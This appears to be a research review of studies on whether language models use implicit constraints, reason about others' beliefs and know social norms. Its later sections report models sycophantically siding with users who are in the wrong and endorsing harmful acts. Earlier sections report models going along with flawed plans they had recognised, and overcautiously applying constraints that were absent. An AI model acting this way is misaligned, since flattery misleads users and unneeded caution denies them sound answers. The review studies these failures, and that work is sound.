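Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios where the constraint was absent, it usually still gave the cautious answer. These errors put it fourth in balanced accuracy, although it came first on the half of the test where constraints applied. Models were overcautious in this way at similar rates for all five kinds of constraint.

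The misses were much less evenly spread. All of GPT-5.4's misses came from the 16 presence scenarios, and none came from the other four kinds of constraint. On questions about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, but one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, whereas arriving at the tyre shop without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. For a user who cares mostly about the second error, pA is still useful, but it can't show whether the model has taken the constraint into account.

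DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, with a selectivity of 0.876 against their 0.867, but the two are tied for practical purposes because the model's margin of error runs from 0.82 to 0.92. A new group of people might well score lower than the original group, because the researchers used the original group's ratings to choose the questions and dropped the ones on which people disagreed.

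### Knowing a fact and using it

In Tang's *BrainBench*, models did badly on questions like the one about sailing to a boat repair dock. Tang argues that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to activate it. Two other studies tested this explanation more directly.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of two small models with downloadable weights. The classifier predicted whether a model was processing a question with a constraint or one without, and it was right 94% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B.

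The researchers then ran each model on a version of the question that stated the constraint, and copied part of the model's internal activity from that run into a run on the ordinary version. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the answer strongly towards the correct option and had little effect on questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing, even though the classifier had worked well on that model. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models represent the fact internally but do not always use it when choosing an answer.

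The copying experiment is fairly good evidence for Qwen3-14B. The classifier is weaker evidence because questions with a constraint contain different words from questions without one, and it may partly have detected that difference. Decoding a map from word statistics did not establish a world model for the same reason. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret because copying had no effect, which does not show where the process fails.

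In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested models for what they call salience bias, the tendency of conspicuous but irrelevant details to draw a model away from what the task requires. Each of their 1,145 items describes an impossible plan and includes numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. For example, one person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, another wants to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and a third hopes to prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model passes if its answer identifies the problem and doesn't include a plan that ignores it.

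The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5%, and eight models passed on less than 30%. Items with more numbers were harder. Models often noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway, and GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of all items. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

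These scores are little evidence of how models perform in ordinary use, because the researchers had items rewritten to hide the problem better whenever a test model spotted it too easily, and kept the versions that produced failures. They also collected no human baseline. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched people on the 100 pairs, passed only 14.4% of these items. The two tests differ in several ways, but it probably matters a great deal that the model in the paired test chooses between two actions, one of which is right, while in the salience test it is asked to help with a plan and has to raise the objection itself.

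Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked again without the misleading story. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, which they take as evidence that the bias suppresses knowledge rather than reflecting a lack of it. That is convincing for these cases, but the models had already identified the problem in them. The test doesn't cover the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 60% of all items for DeepSeek-R1.

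### Prompts that fix the answer

If a model has the knowledge, a better prompt might bring it out. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The model never said "drive" when it received only the question, with the distance set at 100 metres, or when the prompt also told it to act as an expert adviser. It said "drive" 30% of the time when the prompt added facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, and 85% of the time when the prompt instead required it to write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

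The step where the model describes the task seems to have made the difference. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful tries, but as getting the person there in the three failures. Once the model has written that the car must travel, "drive" becomes the natural continuation.

The same prompt could fail completely inside a longer one. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, it produced the right answer in all 100 tries. When Jo put its four steps inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

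Jo attributes the failure to another instruction in the long prompt, "lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In one reply the model wrote "Short answer: Walk" before working through the four steps, so its correct observation that the car had to be there came too late to affect the answer. But this can't fully explain the failure, because with the first profile none of the 20 replies mentioned the constraint at any point. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. The experiment therefore shows that a fix can fail in a longer prompt, but doesn't isolate the cause.

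Jo's two studies also used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so they don't show whether the four steps made the model consider the constraint or just made it favour driving. Li and colleagues used their matched pairs to test four models with three comparable instructions: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a clear improvement, raising selectivity by just 0.04. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because the model applied absent constraints about 43% of the time, up from 12%.

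The salience study has a similar gap. All three of its added instructions, such as telling the model to check first whether the task is feasible, raised the pass rate. But every task in that test is impossible, so a model that learned to object to everything would get a perfect score.

Grading can introduce the same bias. When Li and colleagues told an AI grader which constraint a pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the questions where the constraint was absent. A grader that saw only the question, the right answer and the response made none of these errors. The first grader's errors are a reason to be cautious about another result from Li, Krishnan and Padman, who report that extended reasoning made four models apply absent constraints in most cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had almost no such effect on the matched pairs, where a simple program read the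 chosen option.

### Is the question fair?

One common reaction to the car wash question was that it is a bad question. It leaves out where the car is, and the car might already be at the car wash. It is also strange to ask, since anyone who wants to use a car wash knows the car has to be there. A sensible listener might suspect the speaker means something else and ask for more context, but a forced choice between two words doesn't allow that.

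*The Car Wash Test*, an essay about the puzzle, replies that ordinary conversation already settles the matter. It takes the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to mean that listeners should assume the usual circumstances when a speaker mentions nothing unusual. Here, that means assuming that the user has the car nearby, that it runs, and that the user wants it washed. But the maxims also give the critics some support, because speakers usually avoid asking things with obvious answers, so a cooperative listener has some reason to look for another meaning.

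The models' explanations count against the idea that they assumed the car was already at the car wash. If they had, some of the explanations should have included that assumption. According to Wunderlich, the reasons given in the wrong answers were instead that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. In Jo's first study, the model still recommended walking 70% of the time when it was told that the car was in the driveway.

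The critics have a point about the original wording, and it weakens the car wash question as a test. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's test said "walk". The scenario also seems to have failed the human checks for the 100 pairs, since its identifier is on a list of 15 scenarios that Li and colleagues rewrote but still dropped. But the broader finding mostly holds, because several models also missed the presence constraints in the questions that passed those checks, on which people largely agreed.

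The researcher Marina Danilevsky says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that people would go crazy if a model always asked what they meant, but that they also get angry when it jumps to conclusions. For a question like the car wash one, a model could avoid both problems by answering "drive, unless the car is already there". Asking for clarification makes more sense when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

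### An older puzzle, and the newest models

Danilevsky also says that the car wash example no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. Learning that example might not help them with other questions, such as an older puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. In this puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1 because Alice is also his sister, a fact the question never states.

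Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave the problem to models from about 2023 to early 2025, changing only the numbers, which leaves the difficulty the same. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 tries each. The models answered reliably when asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. So they could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl, but didn't reliably do so when the question was about her brother. Early reasoning models did better on average, but their scores still varied widely with the numbers.

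The study also found signs that exposure to a puzzle can raise scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to do better on versions published before its release than on later ones. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the problem, it went from failing to performing strongly. A model that has learned the car wash question in this way could still miss the same constraint in a question about a tyre shop.

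None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, an informal retest from May 2026 with vaguer wording, most of the chatbots still failed, but this is weak evidence even about the models of that month. The July results for the 100 pairs are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the presence questions correctly, and newer models now match people on SimpleBench. The best current models probably don't often miss constraints this simple, at least when they can reason before answering.

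It is harder to guess how often models apply constraints that are absent. Some of the errors Kelly and colleagues found involved altered riddles, but each variant in their exam preserves the logic of the original question, so the exam doesn't measure whether a model drops a constraint that no longer applies.

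## Can models work out what other people believe and want?

The best language models now score higher than adults on questions about what a character in a written story believes or wants. They have been much less reliable at using what a character believes to predict the character's next action or to choose their own. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than people in one comparison that required action, so this weakness may be shrinking in the strongest models, but there is little evidence for that.

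### What a false-belief story tests

True beliefs are a poor test of theory of mind. A child who knows that a toy is in a box and says that her friend will look there may only be reporting where the toy is. Psychologists therefore use stories in which a character has a false belief. In the best-known one, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To say that Sally will look in the basket, a listener has to set aside what they know and answer based on what Sally saw.

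Longer stories involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. In an example from *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a boy called Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car. While she queues, he sees a blue robot and shouts that he wants that instead, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys a robot instead and tells Leo that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is sad, then opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot.

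To explain Leo's surprise, a reader needs to understand that his mother still believes he wants the car, because she heard only his first request, and that Leo believes she knows about the robot, because he shouted it to her. Psychologists call a belief about someone else's belief a second-order belief. Leo's is false, and it leads him to think his mother is apologising for a lack of robots. A reader who keeps track only of the toys can say what is in the bag but can't explain why Leo is surprised.

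### From the first doubts to scores above people's

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did very well on false-belief stories, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon replied that the result did not hold after trivial changes to the stories. One original story involved a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model he tested still answered that the character expected chocolate.

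*ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, compares this suspicion to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. According to *FANToM* (2023), another such benchmark, models had not reached human level across the tests of the time, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improved their scores.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models the same set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions showed that GPT-4 could work out that the speaker probably didn't realise, but was too cautious to say so when the story left the matter open.

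Newer models do very well on stories like Leo's. Chen and colleagues tell each story in instalments, ask questions along the way, and give credit only if every answer is right. On the stories that a reader can follow without pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and people scored 76.1%. On the stories that combine beliefs with desires, as Leo's does, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% and people scored 25%.

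The lead over people is less certain than it looks. Several human scores for single categories are exact multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that each comes from as few as eight stories. Gemini 3 Pro, which drafted the stories, was also told to write puzzles for second graders, who are seven or eight years old. An adult who gets one wrong is more likely to have read carelessly or answered too briefly than to have failed to understand that people can be mistaken.

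### Predicting what someone will do

Asking what Leo's mother thinks hints that her thoughts matter, but everyday situations seldom come with that hint. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses stories that never say outright that the main character is unaware of a crucial fact. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. One question asks whether Mary is aware of the mould, another whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and a third states that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable.

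The test has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows five of the 21 models.

| Model | Is Mary aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
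| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% suggest that the models regularly answered as though Mary knew what the reader knows, since guessing can't explain scores that low. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would put safety first and alert animal control, as though the neighbour knew about the snake or suspected it.

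Gu and colleagues then added the model's own answer about Mary's awareness to the prompt for the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97% on what she would do, and from 25% to 84% on whether her behavior was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on the last question. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, the main problem was failing to use a relevant fact it already had, much as other models failed to use the fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

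The question about reasonableness can be read another way, since buying mouldy food is a bad outcome even for someone who acted sensibly. Rewording it didn't help the three models Gu and colleagues tried, which all stayed below 30%. The question about Mary's next action is harder to misread, and GPT-5 still got it wrong more than a third of the time. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than the models across the three questions. Some of that advantage comes from how the stories were selected, because three human annotators had to approve every one.

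### Acting on a belief

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they only test whether a model can answer questions about what others will do. They call the ability to predict this literal theory of mind, and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. Psychologists who test people can assume that someone who predicts a partner's move will also take it into account. Riemer and colleagues say this assumption fails for language models, whose reasoning is often inconsistent from one question to the next.

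Their simplest demonstration is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward that a player loses by not making the best response:

regret per round = [(r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)] / T

Here T is the number of rounds, r₁ is the player's reward in the first round, and r₁* is the reward that the best response would have earned. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 per round. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, so their regret is 1.

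Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97, about the same as a random player's. If it had made the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A later model, Llama 3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when it was told what the opponent was about to do. A simple learning program that wasn't told had a regret of 0.08.

Game theory supports choosing the three moves equally often against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but doing so against one who has played rock fifty times in a row wastes an obvious advantage. Riemer and colleagues concede that literal theory of mind is enough when a model only informs a person, who then decides what to do. The tests measure a useful ability but leave out another, so calling them "broken" seems too strong.

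The experiment also has little to do with beliefs, because a program that only counted past moves, and so had no theory of mind, predicted 97.4% of moves.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, designed a task in which the player's goal is to make a character hold a particular belief. For example, the player may have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three goals.

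Six models attempted 600 of these tasks. Forty people did 15 each by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The models also answered questions about stories in which characters had come to hold the same beliefs, and passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, and leaves out two older models that passed almost none of them when they had to act.

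| | Answered all the questions | Produced the belief by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | – | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

These four models rank in the reverse order on acting as on answering questions, so a developer who used the question scores to choose a model for the acting task would have picked the worst one. The drop doesn't measure theory of mind alone, because a model can answer questions one at a time, but to act it has to plan a sequence of moves that leaves every condition true at the end.

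GPT-5 outscored people by 25 points on tasks that involved false beliefs, but both scored just under 90% on tasks that involved only true ones. The people were online workers who had passed two practice tasks, and people with more at stake might do better. The task is also much simpler than ordinary social life. The characters go wherever the player sends them and have no wishes of their own, so success depends on keeping track of who has seen what.

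### Coordinating with a partner

Sometimes two people have to settle on the same choice without talking. They can succeed if one option stands out to both of them and each expects it to stand out to the other. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a game of this kind. In one round, a "tailor" and a "surgeon" must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", since the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

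Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game in which at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models were small, with downloadable weights, and they typically did so in 20% to 30% of the games in which only one player knew. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. The usual mistake in these games was to choose the word for one's own profession, which the partner could not know.

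Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios, so its own associations probably matched the intended answers. The failures are also hard to interpret, because each model played only ten games per condition with each prompt and no people played for comparison. Two strangers might not settle on "bicycle", since anyone can see from the list that "stitches" goes with both "scalpel" and "fabric". But the common failure, in which a surgeon chooses "scalpel" for a partner who knows nothing about surgeons, is a real mistake.

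*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested coordination through movement, gaze and facial expression, with a few spoken exchanges. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. One agent knows which box has the reward and must guide its partner to it or, in other trials, mislead its partner. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the partner opens.

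The researchers ran 200 trials on each of 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Instructing the informed agent to reason about its partner's beliefs did not reliably change its behaviour. Most models gave no clear signal through movement and gaze. One of the largest, InternVL 14B, gave clear signals when it was supposed to help, but the partner's final choice was almost unrelated to them. A hybrid system that Yan and others had presented in 2025, with a separate module for tracking beliefs, succeeded in every condition. Yan and colleagues suggest that an explicit link between beliefs and actions may be enough for tasks like this.

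That may be right, but the models could have failed for more basic reasons. Three of them hardly moved, and another, InternVL 8B, gave better signals without an image. None had more than 15 billion weights, and no people did the task. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026, which are much larger.

### What a failure or a pass can establish

A model can fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons other than lacking a theory of mind. Slater and colleagues first tried their task on people in text form, much as the models received it. When people did unexpectedly badly, the researchers switched to pictures that people could drag, and did not conclude that the people couldn't understand false beliefs.

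When Gu and colleagues combined the reminder about Mary's awareness with tailored instructions to reason, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97% and two other models also scored highly. These models could make the inference when prompted, but that ability may not help a user much, because an assistant will seldom get a reminder of what a customer doesn't know.

A pass, in contrast, can overstate how well a model understands people. The right answer may come from a familiar plot, as with Ullman's popcorn, or from merely tracking what each character believes. The software behind Slater and colleagues' tasks does this tracking automatically, with no broader understanding of people.

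Success on one form of a task may carry over only partly to another, so each form has to be tested separately. GPT-5 answered all the questions correctly but failed to produce the belief on 62 false-belief tasks, and it produced the belief but got a question wrong on another 74. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar split in Riemer and colleagues' rock, paper, scissors game. Its regret was only 0.07, slightly better than the learning program's, although it predicted just 64% of its opponent's moves.

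Another test is to change the setting. Slater and colleagues placed the same goals in a hotel, a hospital, a wedding reception and two other settings, and found that GPT-5's results varied more than people's. They suggest that models may rely on associations between words rather than one general ability. The evidence is slight, however. GPT-5's scores on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across settings, compared with two for people. With only 88 of these tasks in each setting, chance could explain a spread that large.

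GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its successors probably do even better on tasks in which the characters obey every instruction. Slater and colleagues' results don't show how well any model would do with people who have their own motives and may refuse an instruction, such as to go to the cafeteria.

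## Do models know what behaviour is appropriate?

Leading language models can predict how acceptable Americans find an everyday behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview, more accurately than almost any individual American. They are much less accurate about how such judgements differ between countries, and they predict that observers will punish rule-breakers more often than people do. A model that predicts a norm correctly may still give advice that ignores it. When users describe their own quarrels, models often side with them even when most readers of the same story would not.

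### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. In an earlier survey, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

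They scored models and people by mean absolute error, the average distance between someone's ratings and the group's averages. GPT-4.5 had an error of 0.68 points, lower than any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, it still beat 553 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of the participants on the rounded measure.

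The comparison favours the models, because they predicted an average while the people gave their own opinions. If half the participants rate kissing at the movies 2 and half rate it 7, the average is 4.5 and every participant is 2.5 points off, even one who knows exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 4.5 has no error. Models are also suited to this task because they are trained on text by a very large number of people, whose individual quirks tend to cancel out. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard, and only partly a personal preference.

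The same team later removed the mismatch in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* by having 320 people estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked what the population thought, but their errors differed from person to person, so averaging many people's estimates improved accuracy greatly. Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made similar errors. Combining people's estimates with models' estimates gave the most accurate results.

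Some of the shared errors are odd. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted the phrase as reading a novel. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, perhaps because they missed that speaking under one's breath is the polite way to talk there. Like the car wash question, both scenarios omit a detail that determines the answer, so these errors may come more from how the models interpreted a short phrase than from ignorance of the norm.

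### Ninety societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested whether models also know how norms vary. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models estimated the average rating in each society.

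A model can misjudge how large the differences between societies are, or which societies are stricter about a behaviour. To measure the first error, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means that the model's differences are as large as the real ones. To measure the second, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The table gives the averages over all scenarios.

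| Model | Size of the differences (ratio) | Pattern of the differences (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The models understated the differences between societies, putting them at less than half the size the survey found. Allowing for sampling noise raises the ratios of model to survey differences to 0.54 at most and the correlations to 0.40 at most.

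The weak correlations seem to be the more basic problem. A forecaster who is unsure should keep estimates close to the overall average. If the estimates correlate with the truth at r, their expected squared error is smallest when:

standard deviation of estimates = r × standard deviation of true values

With correlations of about 0.3, the best estimates would therefore show differences about 0.3 times their real size. The models' ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49, so the differences they estimated were, if anything, too large given how poorly they predicted which societies differ.

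The models' accuracy also varied by behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. All four models matched the survey more closely for behaviours that people tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly. This would be another case of text leaving out what everyone in a place takes for granted, such as how much talking is normal on a local bus.

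Asking models in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which allows a clean comparison between the two countries. No model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether it was asked in English or in Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were very close to their own estimates for the United States. Among the 90 societies, the United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. The answers were not as close to what Americans said in the survey, where the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. A user who doesn't say where they live will probably get the model's estimate of American norms.

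The survey did not use nationally representative samples. On average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students, and the average age was 28. But GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked about students (0.30 compared with 0.28), so the sample probably doesn't explain much of the result. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 might have done somewhat better if they had reasoned before answering.

### When someone breaks a norm

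People also have expectations about what happens after somebody breaks a norm, which researchers call second-order norms, or metanorms. For example, a stranger who scolds another passenger for cursing may be breaking a norm too.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected judgements of 450 norm violations from 871 people in the United States. In one, James wears his friend's and brother's underwear. Participants said how James and those who found out would feel, and what the observers would and should do. They answered separately for close friends and family, for acquaintances such as coworkers, and for strangers. Six models answered the same questions.

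People expected strangers to disapprove the most and interfere the least. They expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. They expected a verbal or physical confrontation from family and close friends in 35% of cases and from strangers in 8%. Anger, disgust and contempt made up 47% of the emotions they expected in family and close friends, and 65% of those they expected in strangers.

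The models expected more action than people did, mostly gossip and verbal confrontation. The smaller models with downloadable weights overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. But GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 moved towards inaction for strangers, so the strongest models had learned part of the pattern.

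The models also expected close observers to feel shame or guilt only 4% to 11% of the time, while people expected it about 19% of the time. Someone who is ashamed of what a brother did may quietly try to put it right, so a model that overlooks the shame will probably also underestimate how often people do this.

The models predicted less inaction than people did, and the way models answer does not seem to explain this difference. The human percentages combine many people's opinions, so a model that always gives the most likely answer would look more extreme than the group. Rai and colleagues describe doing nothing as people's most common answer in most situations, so a model with this habit should have predicted more inaction than people did.

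The human judgements are a fairly rough standard. Some scenarios had only three raters, and the raters agreed only moderately. They were also predicting behaviour rather than reporting what they had seen. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If these raters did so, the models are even further from real behaviour than from the raters' predictions. Someone who asks a model how coworkers will react to a blunder may end up more worried than necessary.

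### Identifying a norm and ignoring it

Models that predict strangers would condemn a rule-breaker are often lenient when the rule-breaker is the user. Cheng and others call this social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Earlier research on sycophancy mostly examined whether models agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "You did what's right for you" to someone who suspects they did something wrong.

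*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, found that models protect the user's self-image far more often than people do, and that the preference data used in post-training implicitly reward this. One part of the test presents the same conflict from both perspectives and checks whether the model sides with whoever is asking. In an example from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a user asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner first.

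Suppose someone asks a model a general question: may the mother of a teenager go out for an evening without cooking? The model answers that she may, and that a quick message home would be considerate. Then the teenager describes such an evening. The model replies that parents deserve time for themselves, that the teenager's anger is completely valid, and that the teenager should tell the mother to make dinner before going out in future. The reply includes the norm, but the advice would take away the freedom the norm gives the mother. When the mother describes the same evening, the model tells her that she did nothing wrong and should keep her evenings free.

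The model's advice is inconsistent, because the mother can't keep her evenings free and also cook before every outing. Reassuring both people is not necessarily inconsistent, since neither may have done anything wrong. In this example the model knows the norm and would do well in a test like Strimling's, but it fails to base its advice on the norm, much as the models in the previous section often failed to use what they knew about Mary and the mouldy chips.

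Such failures also have causes other than flattery. *Where Norms and References Collide* tested models on instructions for cleaning, tidying and serving that make sense only if the model knows a norm. A robot told to "bring the guest a glass", for example, should choose a clean one. Even the strongest models in the test struggled to identify and apply such norms consistently, especially when the norms were unstated.

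### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the main study of how common social sycophancy is and how it affects people. The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The clearest result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

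The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure looks like the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Models did so 87% of the time if the 48 for that set is a gap in points, or about 58% if it is a ratio.

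The third set consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Among the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, 47% approved. A typical model gave about 1,430 such replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly 10% of all the statements, which is much lower than 47% but still high for acts like forging a signature. Some of the remaining replies may have implied approval by simply helping.

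The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old. There is little evidence on how often models from late 2026 take the user's side in a quarrel.

Sycophancy is hard to measure. *ELEPHANT* also scores single replies for validating the user's feelings, softening criticism and accepting the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that these scores count warmth as sycophancy. A reply can be sympathetic and still say that the user should apologise. *FIGS* found that deliberately cold replies could pass *ELEPHANT*'s scoring, although most failed the *FIGS* measure of whether a reply gave an appropriate amount of validation. Comparing a model's replies to both sides of a conflict avoids this problem because it checks whom the model supports, not how warm its replies are.

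### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who had an agreeable adviser with those who had a critical one, on seven-point scales.

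| Experiment | People | How far they felt in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

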